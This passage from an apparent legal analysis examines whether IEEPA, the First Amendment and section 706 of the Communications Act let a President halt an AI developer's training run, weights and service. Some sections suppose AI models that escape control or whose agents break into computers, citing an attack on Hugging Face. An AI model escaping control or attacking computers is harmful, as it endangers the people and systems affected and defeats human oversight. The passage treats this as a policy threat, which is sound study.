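Under Beetlestone's test, a halt order that cut off the example developer's millions of foreign users would be legally vulnerable whatever its purpose. Under Nichols's test, the President could improve his chances by declaring that he wanted to stop a model from breaking into computers, and that the loss of essays and translations was incidental. But section 1701 requires a foreign threat, so he has reason to cite things that cross the border, such as stolen weights or advice to foreign hackers. The more he emphasizes information reaching foreigners, the more easily the developer can show that information was the target.

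### Published and secret weights

The exception is strongest for published weights. If the developer posts its weights for anyone to download, a ban on posting them would directly restrict the export of a file. The government would have to argue that the file is a machine rather than information, and it could cite ChemPlan. The developer's strongest answer is that every downloader gets the same file, which was finished before anyone asked for it, so it falls on the protected side of the line in *Amirnazmi*. The statute's list also helps the developer, because it includes CD-ROMs and tapes, which nobody can read or play without a machine. A court might still distinguish software that acts in the world from a recording, and Congress did not have such software in mind in 1994.

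The government's best argument for secret weights is the exclusion for controlled exports. In another sanctions programme, the Treasury's definition of exempt information in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306* depends partly on whether an item is publicly available. A company that keeps its weights in a guarded data centre can hardly claim to be contributing to the free exchange of ideas that Congress wanted to protect. The developer would reply that the exception covers "any information", including commercial information, and does not require publication.

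The President could strengthen his position by first having Commerce put the weights under export control, as it did with two whole models in June. That would bar their unlicensed export, so he would need IEEPA mainly for steps that export law does not cover. An order to guard the weights inside the United States is easier to defend, because the exception protects imports and exports, not how a company stores its files. The government could not avoid the exception simply by citing the threat of spying. In 2014 Congress expressly allowed IEEPA sanctions against people who commit economic espionage in cyberspace, but both judges in the TikTok cases held that such sanctions must still respect the exception.

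### Answers to foreign users

An answer sent from Texas to a customer in Berlin is information crossing a border, whether or not the model that produced it also counts as information. If the government bars the developer from sending a summary of American tax law that the customer asked for, it has restricted the export of a text.

The government's strongest argument is that the model's text does not exist when the customer subscribes. The model writes it on request for one person, much as ChemPlan calculated a forecast. Judge Beetlestone refused to enter a "technical and metaphysical debate" over whether a TikTok video exists before a user opens the app, because shutting the platform would damage a huge public exchange either way. Her reasoning applies only partly to chatbots, because a chatbot's answer usually reaches one person, while a popular video reaches millions.

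The argument supports a narrow ban much better than a complete shutdown. A customised tool that plans chemical production for one foreign ministry is close to what Amirnazmi sold. A general model also explains news stories, translates novels and repeats facts from published books, and a ban on serving anyone abroad would stop all of that. The developer could compare a model subscription to a magazine subscription, which the Treasury exempts even though future issues are unwritten when the reader pays.

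The protection for personal communications is less useful to the developer. TikTok only carries messages between friends, but a chatbot company supplies the replies and often charges for them, so value passes between the participants. A free service avoids that problem, but a court would still have to decide whether an exchange with software is "personal".

Agents would be the easiest part of the service to restrict. An agent that logs into a server, runs code and moves money does more than inform its user. An order limited to those functions would resemble Nichols's example of closing a newspaper for smuggling drugs, because it would target conduct and could leave written answers unrestricted.

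### A training run that has produced nothing yet

The developer's claim under IEEPA's exception for informational materials is weakest for a halted training run. The model is unfinished, nobody has ordered a copy, and the computation involves no imports or exports. Under the Treasury's rule, the exception also doesn't cover services that help create informational materials. If the President used IEEPA to forbid use of the leased chips, he would be regulating equipment in Texas.

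The developer's best reply relies on the word "indirectly". Nichols thought that cutting off a newspaper's ink to suppress its reporting would violate the exception, and he criticised the Treasury for assuming that it could always regulate services used to create materials, whatever its purpose in doing so. If the proclamation justified a ban on the chips by saying that the finished model would give foreigners dangerous knowledge, the ban would resemble cutting off the ink. If it instead cited a danger that the model would escape or attack computers, the comparison would fail, but the President would have to show that the danger had a foreign source. Beetlestone's test helps the developer less here than in a challenge to a ban on a public service, because stopping a training run has no immediate effect on any exchange of information.

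### The First Amendment and platform bans

Trump issued orders against TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat on the same day in August 2020. American WeChat users sued in San Francisco, and in September Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the ban on constitutional grounds, which the TikTok judges avoided. Many of the users spoke Chinese and had no practical substitute for reaching their relatives and communities, so Beeler found serious questions about whether the ban amounted to censorship. Even if it applied regardless of what people said, she thought it probably burdened far more speech than necessary. The government had offered little evidence that a total ban would make the country safer, and it could have tried something narrower, such as keeping the app off government devices.

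The blog post *Another Court Rejects Trump’s Censorial Anti-TikTok EO* says the court struck down the order. But Judge Beeler's ruling was provisional, and the law firm O’Melveny noted that the injunctions blocked the TikTok and WeChat bans only until the litigation ended.

The Supreme Court was more favourable to the government in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025. Congress had passed a law in 2024 that would bar American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The justices unanimously upheld the law, assuming without deciding that it restricted speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny, which courts use for rules that burden speech without singling out a topic or opinion. Such a rule survives if it serves an important public interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The Court held that the law met this test as a way to prevent China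 from collecting the data of 170 million Americans.

*Garland* gives limited support to a President who justifies a halt on grounds unrelated to the content of a model's outputs, such as the model's ability to hack hospitals. IEEPA's exception was not at issue in the case because Congress had passed a separate law, after spending years gathering evidence for it. That law also let TikTok continue under another owner, whereas a developer could not avoid a halt by selling the company. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and depended on a foreign adversary's control of the app.

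The Constitution and the exception also protect different people. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the Berlin customer could not rely on the Constitution, although an American customer could. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda addressed to them, because the requirement burdened their right to receive it.

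### Are a model's answers speech?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect a model's answers as an extension of the user's own speech. Someone who asks a model to draft a campaign leaflet intends to communicate, just as if he had hired a writer. They do not expect courts to recognise the model itself as a speaker. Corporations have speech rights because they are associations of people, which a model is not.

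The strongest argument for protecting model outputs is that readers may benefit from a text regardless of who or what produced it. *Lamont* protected Americans' access to foreign propaganda even though its writers lived abroad. But Mark and Scher think that having a listener is not enough to make something speech, since a person can hear a tree fall and the sound is still not speech. A court may therefore still look for a human intention behind the words, which is easy to find when a user asks for a poem but harder to find when an agent sends thousands of messages its user did not foresee.

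In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with it and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the words were speech, and she let most of the case continue. She also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

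*Garcia* leaves the example developer free to argue that its model's outputs are protected speech, but does not establish that they are. Conway was deciding whether a mother could seek damages for a past injury, while a halt order would block a service's outputs in advance for everyone. Judges are usually much more suspicious of advance restrictions, and the American users who lost access would be better placed to bring a speech claim than a company defending a chatbot in a wrongful death case.

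### Code as speech

*Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) is one of three software disputes that shaped the law on whether weights are speech. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A Ninth Circuit panel found that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* never became binding precedent.

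Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export them in a printed book but not electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Eric Corley's magazine published a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order barring him from posting it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act targeted the program's ability to unlock discs rather than any idea it expressed. It found that the government's interest in preventing piracy justified the restriction.

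In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for 3D-printing a pistol while officials considered whether the files needed an export licence. The company sued, and in 2015 a federal judge in Texas refused to block the restriction. The Fifth Circuit affirmed in 2016 because blocking it might permanently harm national security, but did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018, but states then went to court to keep the files offline.

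The Fifth Circuit's caution is discouraging for a developer in Texas, because a file that lets strangers make a weapon may stay offline for years while judges leave the constitutional question open. Mark and Scher find the same tendency in Arizona, where a court let the prosecution proceed against an engineer who was accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor and who argued that code is speech. Courts in such cases have disagreed about whether software is speech, but they have usually accepted the government's reason for regulating what the software does.

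### Are weights more like a machine or a book?

Mark and Scher think courts will protect training algorithms because programmers write and discuss source code. They think courts will not protect weights, because nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter and a computer uses those numbers to determine how to respond to an input. They liken weights to object code and read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code. But *Bernstein* involved only source code, and the panel left the status of object code undecided.

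The developer could reply that speech need not be directly readable by humans. A compressed music file is also a string of numbers, and a government ban on a song would not become acceptable because it named the file instead. Researchers also publish weights so that others can examine and modify them, which makes the file part of a scientific exchange. But somebody composed the song in a music file, whereas training produces weights automatically, and their makers cannot fully explain what most of the numbers do.

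The developer could also reply that the weights are equipment for producing speech, since its model now serves as a press for millions of people. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. Although ink expresses nothing by itself, a government that can single out a newspaper's supplies can control the newspaper. Mark and Scher acknowledge the related objection that a language model's function is to produce expression, so its functional and expressive parts are hard to separate.

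This is the developer's better argument because it does not depend on whether anyone can read the weights, but it would not give the developer complete immunity. The government regulates printing plants for fire safety, and it could likewise regulate a model that breaks into computers if it had evidence of the danger and did not use the rule to control opinions.

### Orders in advance

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids a communication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a court may prevent disclosure only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

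In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin found that the government had justified stopping *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that free speech is of little use to people killed by the weapon. The case ended before an appeals court could rule, because a newspaper printed similar information. The ruling is the closest precedent for suppressing dangerous technical knowledge, but it does not bind other courts.

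The same requirement would probably defeat an order against publishing weights if a court treated them as fully protected speech and the government could offer only forecasts. Mark and Scher observed in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power as the bomb's had been. The attack on Hugging Face has since given the government a real example, but a court might still doubt that releasing a particular model would surely cause irreparable damage to the nation.

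A licensing rule would be easier to defend in court than an outright moratorium. Mark and Scher classify a rule that developers need approval before they publish weights or open a model to customers as an "administrative prior restraint". Courts can accept one if officials apply clear standards, decide promptly, allow judicial review and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. A content-neutral rule may not need these safeguards. Mark and Scher think a moratorium comes close to the kind of order the *Times* defeated. A halt order that closed a public service "until further notice" would have the same weakness, but the President could reduce it by stating what the company must fix and when officials would decide.

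If a court found that the order targeted particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, the government would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it would need a compelling reason and a rule that restricts little more speech than that reason requires. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) shows that the government can meet this standard. The Supreme Court let Congress ban Americans from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups because the training could free resources for violence. It did not require proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think that help with biological weapons would fit this reasoning better than loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract. The same reasoning would also support filtering dangerous answers much better than switching off a whole model.

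### Stopping publication and stopping computation

A training run looks less like speech than any other part of AI development, because chips perform calculations and no one receives a message from them. Mark and Scher place hardware outside the First Amendment, but they warn that courts might treat a ban on development as a prior restraint if judges decided that the Constitution protects AI itself. The government could answer that concern well if its order only stopped the computation, because the engineers could still publish their algorithms, describe their results and criticise the President.

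The government's purpose could undo this advantage. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, and the state could have closed any other business on the same ground. Beetlestone refused to apply that case to TikTok because the government had singled out one app for shutdown. A President who halted one developer after complaining about its chatbot's politics would invite the same objection, and the ink tax case would support that objection. Rules that applied to every cluster above a certain size and rested on evidence about cyberattacks or escape would be much safer legally.

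Stopping researchers from publishing is much harder to defend, even though it might matter as much. Mark and Scher recall that in 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others voluntarily withheld findings relevant to an atomic bomb. One finding concerned graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had mismeasured it and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. A President could ask researchers to keep AI methods secret in the same way, but if they refused, he would need a statute and would have to satisfy the Pentagon Papers standard for work that belongs to ordinary academic debate.

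An order limited to computation would therefore stop the developer from training models but not from publishing its training method. A foreign laboratory with enough chips could then use that method to start its own training run.

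## Section 706 of the Communications Act, and whether a data centre is a communications facility

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lacks the two features of IEEPA that best protect an American developer. The President can use it without a foreign threat or a foreign interest in property, and it has no exception for informational materials, although the First Amendment still applies. But it gives him powers over radio and wire communications, and a training run is mainly a calculation. His power over the example developer therefore depends on which parts of its two Texas data centres count as communications equipment.

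### The powers and their triggers

Section 706 appears in *Title 47* of the U.S. Code as section 606, under the heading "War powers of President". Three of its paragraphs could matter to a developer. They refer to the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and telephone companies.

| Paragraph | When it applies | What the President may do |
|---|---|---|
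| (a) | During a war in which the United States is engaged | Order carriers to give priority to messages essential to national defence |
| (c) | After he proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or to preserve American neutrality | Suspend or amend FCC rules on equipment that emits electromagnetic radiation; close radio stations and certain devices, or put them under a federal department |
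| (d) | After he proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States | Suspend or amend FCC rules on wire facilities; close those facilities, or put them under a federal department |

Paragraph (b) forbids people to obstruct communications by physical force in wartime and lets the President use troops against them. It would not help against AI agents that break into computers, because they use no physical force.

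An AI emergency would easily satisfy paragraph (c). The President could declare a national emergency over the attack on Hugging Face, name section 706 in the proclamation and state that he considered action necessary for national security. Paragraph (c) would apply even though the agents were American, so it covers loss of control of a model, the danger that fits IEEPA worst.

Paragraph (d) is much harder to trigger. West (2021), in *Building Cyber Walls*, points out that it requires a state or threat of war, not just an emergency, and that most cyberattacks will not meet that standard. West, a military lawyer, was writing about attacks by people, and an escaped model built in Texas is even further from the ordinary idea of war. Congress did not write a foreign-source test into (d), but it is hard to describe a threat of war without naming an adversary. A President could more plausibly proclaim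 a threat of war if a foreign army were using stolen American models to prepare an attack.

Some well-known warnings about section 706 overlook this difference. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, wrote in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* that the "interest of the national security" was all a President needed to shut down internet and telephone networks. The President also needs a proclaimed state or threat of war. Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, described both triggers correctly in a speech reprinted in TelecomTV's *FCC Commissioner Rosenworcel speaks out on govt Internet shutdowns* (2020).

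The Act does not define "war", and an FCC regulation circularly defines a wartime emergency as an event that permits the President to use his section 706 powers. CERL's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, by the former FCC official Matthew Conaty, argues that courts would probably leave the matter to the President. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), which arose from the government's wartime control of telephone lines, the Supreme Court held that judges could not review a "mere excess or abuse of discretion" by the President, but it distinguished this from "a want of power". A developer could accept that the President decides whether war threatens and still argue that Congress never gave him power over the developer's chips.

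The President may suspend or amend rules under (c) for as long as he sees fit. Under (d), his actions must end within six months of the end of the war or threat, or earlier if Congress passes a concurrent resolution. That resolution needs no presidential signature, so it is probably unenforceable after *INS v. Chadha*. A developer might argue that all of paragraph (d) is therefore invalid, because Congress would not have granted the power without that check. The Act's separability clause, which preserves the remaining provisions if one is invalid, makes that argument difficult.

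### Compensation and penalties

Paragraph (e) requires the President to determine "just compensation" when the government uses or controls private equipment. He certifies the amount to Congress, which must appropriate the money. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 per cent of it and may sue for the rest. If the President certified $400 million and the developer believed it was owed $1 billion, the developer would receive $300 million and could sue for another $700 million.

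Section 706 requires compensation for the "use or control" of a facility, but not for closing one. If the President switched off the developer's network without taking it over, the developer might therefore have to rely on the Constitution's protection of property. A halt order needs only the power to close facilities, so it might cost the government less than a takeover.

The penalties date from 1951 and are small for a large company. A firm that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000, although the general federal law on criminal fines probably raises that. An engineer or executive who wilfully disobeys faces a more serious penalty of up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years if he intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

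### From naval radio to the internet "kill switch"

Section 706 grew out of the Radio Act of 1912. Licences under that Act allowed the President to close or seize radio stations "in time of war or public peril or disaster", and paragraph (c) of Section 706 repeats those words almost unchanged. The law professor Opderbeck recounts in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* how President Wilson used the 1912 Act to put all radio stations under the Navy during the First World War. In 1934 Congress carried the power into the new Communications Act.

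The original section let the President close only radio stations. Congress added paragraph (d), which covers wire facilities, on 26 January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, when wire communication meant telephone calls and telegrams.

The Institute for Law & AI writes that paragraph (c) has never been used, and a telecommunications lawyer says the same of the war powers as a whole in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed*. But the Code's notes record that President Roosevelt issued Executive Order 8964, on the control of radio stations and the priority of messages, on 10 December 1941, and that President Truman revoked it in 1947, citing section 606. Conaty also found a Korean War case, *Bendix Aviation Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, that dealt directly with paragraph (a). No President appears to have used the section against the internet, so a government lawyer could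 cite precedents for radio but not for computing.

The modern dispute began with cybersecurity bills. In June 2010, Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper proposed to let the President declare a cyber emergency and isolate critical infrastructure for up to 30 days, extendable to 120 with the approval of Congress. Critics called this an internet "kill switch". The sponsors replied that the 1934 Act already gave the President broader powers, which their bill would limit. Philip Reitinger, a Homeland Security official, had testified that section 706 already addressed presidential emergency authority. The bill failed, largely because of fears about presidential power over the internet.

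The Senate committee's report on the bill is now the standard evidence that a kill switch already exists. Opderbeck quotes the committee's view that section 706 lets the President take over wire communications and "shut a network down". But in the report's next sentence, the committee doubted that he could order "a lesser action", such as blocking one malicious signature, or direct "a company outside of the communications sector", such as a power plant, to protect its networks. The second doubt helps AI developers, because they merely use networks and are more like the power plant than a telephone company.

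A 2010 committee is also weak authority on what Congress meant in 1942. West found no sign that Congress as a whole had accepted the claim, and traced the first official mention of the Act as a source of presidential power in cyberspace to a 2009 White House policy review. Opderbeck was more worried, noting that policymakers had left the debate assuming that the power existed, so dropping the kill switch from later bills had changed little. He wanted Congress to state which layer of the network an emergency order could affect and what kinds of measures the President could take.

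Rosenworcel revived the issue in January 2020, after India had cut off the internet in the Kashmir Valley for about six months under an 1885 law. She warned that an American shutdown would need only an opinion from the Attorney General that section 706 allowed it. Wheeler's *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* (Brookings, 2024) reported that section 706 was among the powers collected in secret emergency documents kept in a White House safe, and urged Congress to hold hearings.

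Conaty focuses on paragraph (a), which lets the President make carriers prioritise some messages over others. He fears that a President could use it to slow hostile websites or the data centres that host them. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications* lists his remedies, which include clearer definitions, time limits and review by courts and Congress.

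Representative Anna Eshoo's 2020 bill would have gone further. It would have let the President act under section 706 only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means, according to her office's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*. The President would have had 12 hours to notify congressional leaders. The order would have lapsed 48 hours after that unless three-fifths of each chamber, including a quarter of the minority party, approved it or the leaders agreed to more time. The government would also have had to compensate providers and their customers for a shutdown.

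Congress did not pass it. As of April 2026, the last amendment listed in the U.S. Code's *War powers of President* was a renumbering in 1984.

### Could a computer be a "device" under paragraph (c)?

Paragraph (c) would suit a President best because he could use it in any declared emergency. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI suggested that the paragraph might let him close or seize computers and data centres that run AI systems capable of aiding navigation. The institute reasoned that many modern computers emit radiation in the range the paragraph covers and could serve as navigational aids, but it called such a use unprecedented and unlikely.

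The closing power applies to a "station for radio communication" and to a device that can emit radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

The developer's chips meet the frequency test because they run at one or two billion cycles a second, and electronics working at that speed leak a little radio noise. The navigation test is the problem. According to West's account of the 1951 hearings, Congress included it because the military feared that enemy aircraft and missiles would steer towards American cities by following radio signals. Truman had declared an emergency over the Korean War, so the Defense Department asked Congress to extend the section from stations to devices.

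Senators worried that the bill's first draft would cover everyday equipment. Major General Francis Ankenbrandt of the Air Force assured them that the military wanted only equipment an enemy could use for homing. He did not think the bill was meant to cover televisions, police radios or taxi radios. David Smith, speaking for radio and television manufacturers, wanted a limit written into the bill, warning that it could otherwise cover electric razors, lamps, telephones and oil heaters. He proposed a limit based on distance, because nobody could detect such devices from more than a few feet away, or perhaps a few hundred. Congress then adopted the five-mile limit to keep ordinary devices out.

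A rack of AI chips falls on the same side of that limit as the razor. It emits radio noise only as a by-product. Metal cabinets and walls weaken that noise, and a pilot five miles away could not navigate by it. An enemy could find the building on a satellite photograph, but that would not make the chips a navigation beacon.

The institute's theory depends on a different meaning of "navigational aid". If a model can plan a drone's route, the computer running it helps someone navigate, and the drone may be far more than five miles away. A judge who looked only at dictionary meanings might find this arguable, but it fits the rest of the sentence badly. Congress specified a range of frequencies and a distance, which make sense if the navigator follows the radiation but have little to do with calculating a route. The institute's reading would also let the President close any office whose computers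 can display a map.

The memorandum acknowledges a further difficulty with fibre, since some data centres send data as light through optical cable. Light is electromagnetic radiation, but the infrared light used in long-distance fibre has a frequency roughly two thousand times the statute's ceiling.

The power to change FCC rules is broader, because it applies to every device "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", with no mention of navigation. Werbach notes in *The Federal Computer Commission* that FCC regulations apply to every personal computer ever made, and similar limits on radio interference apply to servers. In theory, a President could tighten those limits until no AI cluster met them.

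Paragraph (g) blocks this route because it bars the President from making any amendment to FCC rules "which the Commission would not be authorized by law to make". The FCC may regulate a computer's radio noise to protect radio communications, but it has no authority to stop a company from training a model, so the President cannot use its interference rules to do so. For the same reason, the President could not add a licensing system for training runs to the FCC's regulations.

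That leaves the developer's actual radio stations. The Act defines a station as one equipped for radio communication or for transmitting energy by radio. A backup satellite dish would qualify, and perhaps the Wi-Fi transmitters in the offices. Under a current federal regulation reprinted by FindLaw, radio stations are "subject to closure" if the government considers them a threat to national security. Closing the developer's stations would force its staff to use wired connections, but it would not stop the cluster, which runs over cables.

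### What counts as wire communication

The Communications Act defines wire communication as the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection. The definition includes the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission", for example those for receiving and forwarding messages. The Act defines radio communication in a parallel way. It does not define "facility", and it defines "station" only for radio, although paragraph (d) also refers to stations for wire communication.

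West doubts that the internet belongs under paragraph (d), partly because Congress has distinguished wire communications from electronic ones. But West's example of that distinction comes from a 1986 privacy law. The definition in the 1934 Act covers signals of all kinds sent over any cable, and internet traffic consists of signals sent mostly over cables. A court could therefore accept that the phrase covers an internet provider's network, even though nobody in 1942 had such a network in mind.

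Section 706 fits a data centre much less well. The building is full of cables, but the company built it to compute. The government would have to argue that the computing is incidental to the transmission. In a training run the reverse is true, because the chips exchange signals to finish a calculation. A steel mill in 1942 had a telephone exchange that the President could have closed under paragraph (d), but that did not make the blast furnace a communications facility. If it had, Truman could have tried to take control of the mills under section 706 in 1952.

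The D.C. Circuit made a similar distinction in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), when it struck down an FCC rule that required digital televisions to include technology limiting the copying of broadcasts. The FCC had argued that televisions were "apparatus" incidental to radio communication. The court held that the FCC's general authority over apparatus did not extend beyond the transmission, so it could not regulate what a set did after the broadcast had arrived. A developer could make the same argument about chips that process data after a cable has delivered it. The case concerned the FCC's powers rather than the President's, but the court interpreted definitions that also govern section 706.

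### The developer's cables, service and rented chips

The short cables that connect chips within each building carry signals from one point to another. Read literally, the Act's definition of wire communication covers them, but it would also cover the wiring of a lift or a thermostat. The Act's opening sections limit it to interstate and foreign communication, and signals between neighbouring racks never leave the building. A court would probably treat the cables as parts of a computer.

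The fibre between the two sites is the government's best target, because it carries signals over a distance as a telephone line does. If the developer leases it from a telecommunications company whose cables also carry interstate traffic, the fibre is very likely a facility for wire communication. If the developer owns a private line used only for training, it could object that both ends are in Texas and that the line carries no interstate communication. The government would reply that paragraph (d) covers "any facility" and that the two sites form part of a system connected to the rest of the country. That dispute could go either way, but even if the government won, the President would gain power over only the line and the equipment that sends and receives its signals.

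The service to customers falls between these cases. People in other states and countries send questions over the internet, and the company's servers receive them and return answers. The routers and gateway servers that handle this traffic arguably provide the receipt and delivery in the definition. The chips that generate the answers are harder to include because they are at one end of the exchange, like a person on a telephone call, and the Act treats the telephone line differently from the person talking on it.

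The President could take the service offline without establishing that a data centre is a communications facility. He could order internet providers to cut off the data centres they serve. The providers' lines plainly exist for wire communication, and the order would go to the providers instead of the developer. Officials could also work through an existing system for telecommunications, whereas nothing comparable exists for supervising AI companies. President Obama's Executive Order 13618 delegated most of the section 706 powers to the director of the White House science office, once the President has issued the necessary proclamation. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, describes a "survivable and enduring management structure" to support the use of those powers.

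The same distinction applies if the developer rents its chips from a big cloud company. The provider's long-distance fibre would probably count as a wire facility even if the provider sold no telephone service, because paragraph (d) is not limited to carriers. The rented chips would be no more a communications facility than chips the developer owned. Closing the provider's network to stop one customer would also cut off many others, perhaps including hospitals and banks. Suspending only the developer's account would be far more sensible, but paragraph (d) lets the President close or control a facility and does not mention refusing service to a particular customer. In 2010 the Senate committee also doubted whether it allowed lesser actions.

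The power of control might solve that problem. If a federal department took charge of the network equipment, its own staff could block only the developer's traffic. The government would then owe compensation under paragraph (e) and need engineers able to run the network.

### The broadband ruling and the end of agency deference

Opderbeck feared in 2013 that supporters of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, had accidentally strengthened the case for presidential emergency powers over the internet. The FCC had claimed wide authority over the internet in order to impose net neutrality rules. If that claim succeeded, he reasoned, the emergency powers attached to the FCC's authority might extend to the internet too.

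In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit rejected the FCC's latest attempt to classify broadband as a "telecommunications service", which would have let the agency regulate providers as common carriers, companies that must serve the public on fair terms. The court held that broadband is an "information service", which the Act defines as offering the ability to generate, store, process or retrieve information "via telecommunications". The Act defines telecommunications as sending a user's information without changing it.

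The ruling narrows paragraph (a), which lets the President give orders only to a "carrier subject to this chapter". A company that sells only broadband is not acting as a carrier, so the President would have trouble ordering it to prioritize military traffic. Many broadband companies also sell telephone service or leased lines, and he could still direct those services. Conaty had warned that the FCC's attempts to broaden the definition of "carrier" might expand this power, but the ruling has removed much of that risk. Even an order to a true carrier would give some messages priority without banning others, so a developer would probably notice only a slower connection.

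The effect on paragraph (d) is smaller than it may appear, because that paragraph refers to wire facilities, not carriers or telecommunications services, and a cable is a wire facility whichever rules govern its owner. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* explains that classifying a service as an information service removes it from the common carrier rules but leaves it under Title I of the Act.

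The definitions help the developer more when applied to its own business. A chatbot takes a question and generates something new, so it fits the statutory definition of an information service more closely than broadband does. The developer could point out that Congress described such a service as offered "via telecommunications", which separates the service from the transmission. Congress wrote those definitions in 1996 and did not change section 706 to match, so they support the developer's argument but do not settle it.

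The Sixth Circuit relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended a 40-year-old rule requiring judges to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may consider the agency's view, which carries more weight if the agency has held it consistently since Congress passed the law.

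If the FCC announced during an AI crisis that data centres were facilities for wire communication, a court would now give that reading little weight, because the FCC would have adopted it decades after Congress passed the statute and in response to the crisis. Before 2024, government lawyers could have argued that judges had to accept the reading if it was reasonable. An Attorney General's opinion of the kind Rosenworcel described might be enough for the President to issue an order, but it would not bind a judge reviewing the order.

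*Loper Bright* also weakens one argument against a kill switch. West relied partly on the FCC's own interpretations to show that the internet lies outside section 706, and courts are not bound by those either. The FCC has also changed its position on broadband several times, so neither side can cite a consistent agency view. The decision does not remove discretion that Congress expressly gave the President. Paragraphs (c) and (d) let him act if he "deems it necessary", and judges may still defer to him on that, but the meaning of "facility" is a question of law for the court.

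### What closing a link would do

Even if the President won every argument about cables, he could isolate the data centres but not stop the work inside them. If the developer's agents were attacking other companies' computers, cutting the outside lines would immediately stop the attack from those buildings, though copies already running elsewhere could continue it. Isolation would also prevent a spy from sending the model weights out over the internet, but an employee could still leave with them on a disk. Paragraph (d) gives the President no obvious power to make the company account for its copies of the weights.

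All customers, American and foreign, would lose the service from those buildings. Employees in other cities could not reach the model either, but those at the data centres could keep running it over the local network.

By cutting the fibre between the sites, the President would interrupt the example developer's training run, much as taking away the leased chips would. Engineers could resume it in one building, but if each site held half of the computing power, the remaining work would take about twice as long. The company could use the second building to train another model.

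A training run in a single building does not need an outside connection for its basic calculation. Ramzanali (2026), in *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told the Senate that AI data centres depend on fibre networks to move data in and out. That dependence matters most before and after training. Once the company has copied its training data into the building, the chips can work through it for weeks offline. Cutting the connection would stop any part of the run that draws fresh data from elsewhere or sends agents to practise on live websites. Staff who normally supervise from another city would have to travel to Texas.

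A company that expected such an order could prepare by storing its data locally, keeping engineers on site and fitting its most important training run into one building. The run would still need an outside electricity supply, but section 706 gives the President no authority to cut a power line, because it carries energy rather than messages.

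## How a court challenge to a halt order would run

A developer that received a halt order would probably obey it while challenging it in court. It could instead ignore the order and argue in its defence that the order was unlawful, but if the judge disagreed, its executives could go to prison.

### Filing the lawsuit

The example developer could sue in Washington, where the officials work, or in Texas, where the order stops its chips. It could perhaps also sue in the district where it is headquartered. In Texas, *Van Loon* would help its case, but it would also face the Fifth Circuit's caution over files for 3D-printed guns.

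The company would sue the department that enforces the order and the official in charge, usually the Secretary of the Treasury or of Commerce. Courts are very reluctant to issue an injunction against a President personally, but they can forbid his subordinates to carry out his order. The steel companies sued Truman's Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, for the same reason.

If the government relied on two statutes, the developer might need two lawsuits, as Anthropic did in 2026.

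### Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon

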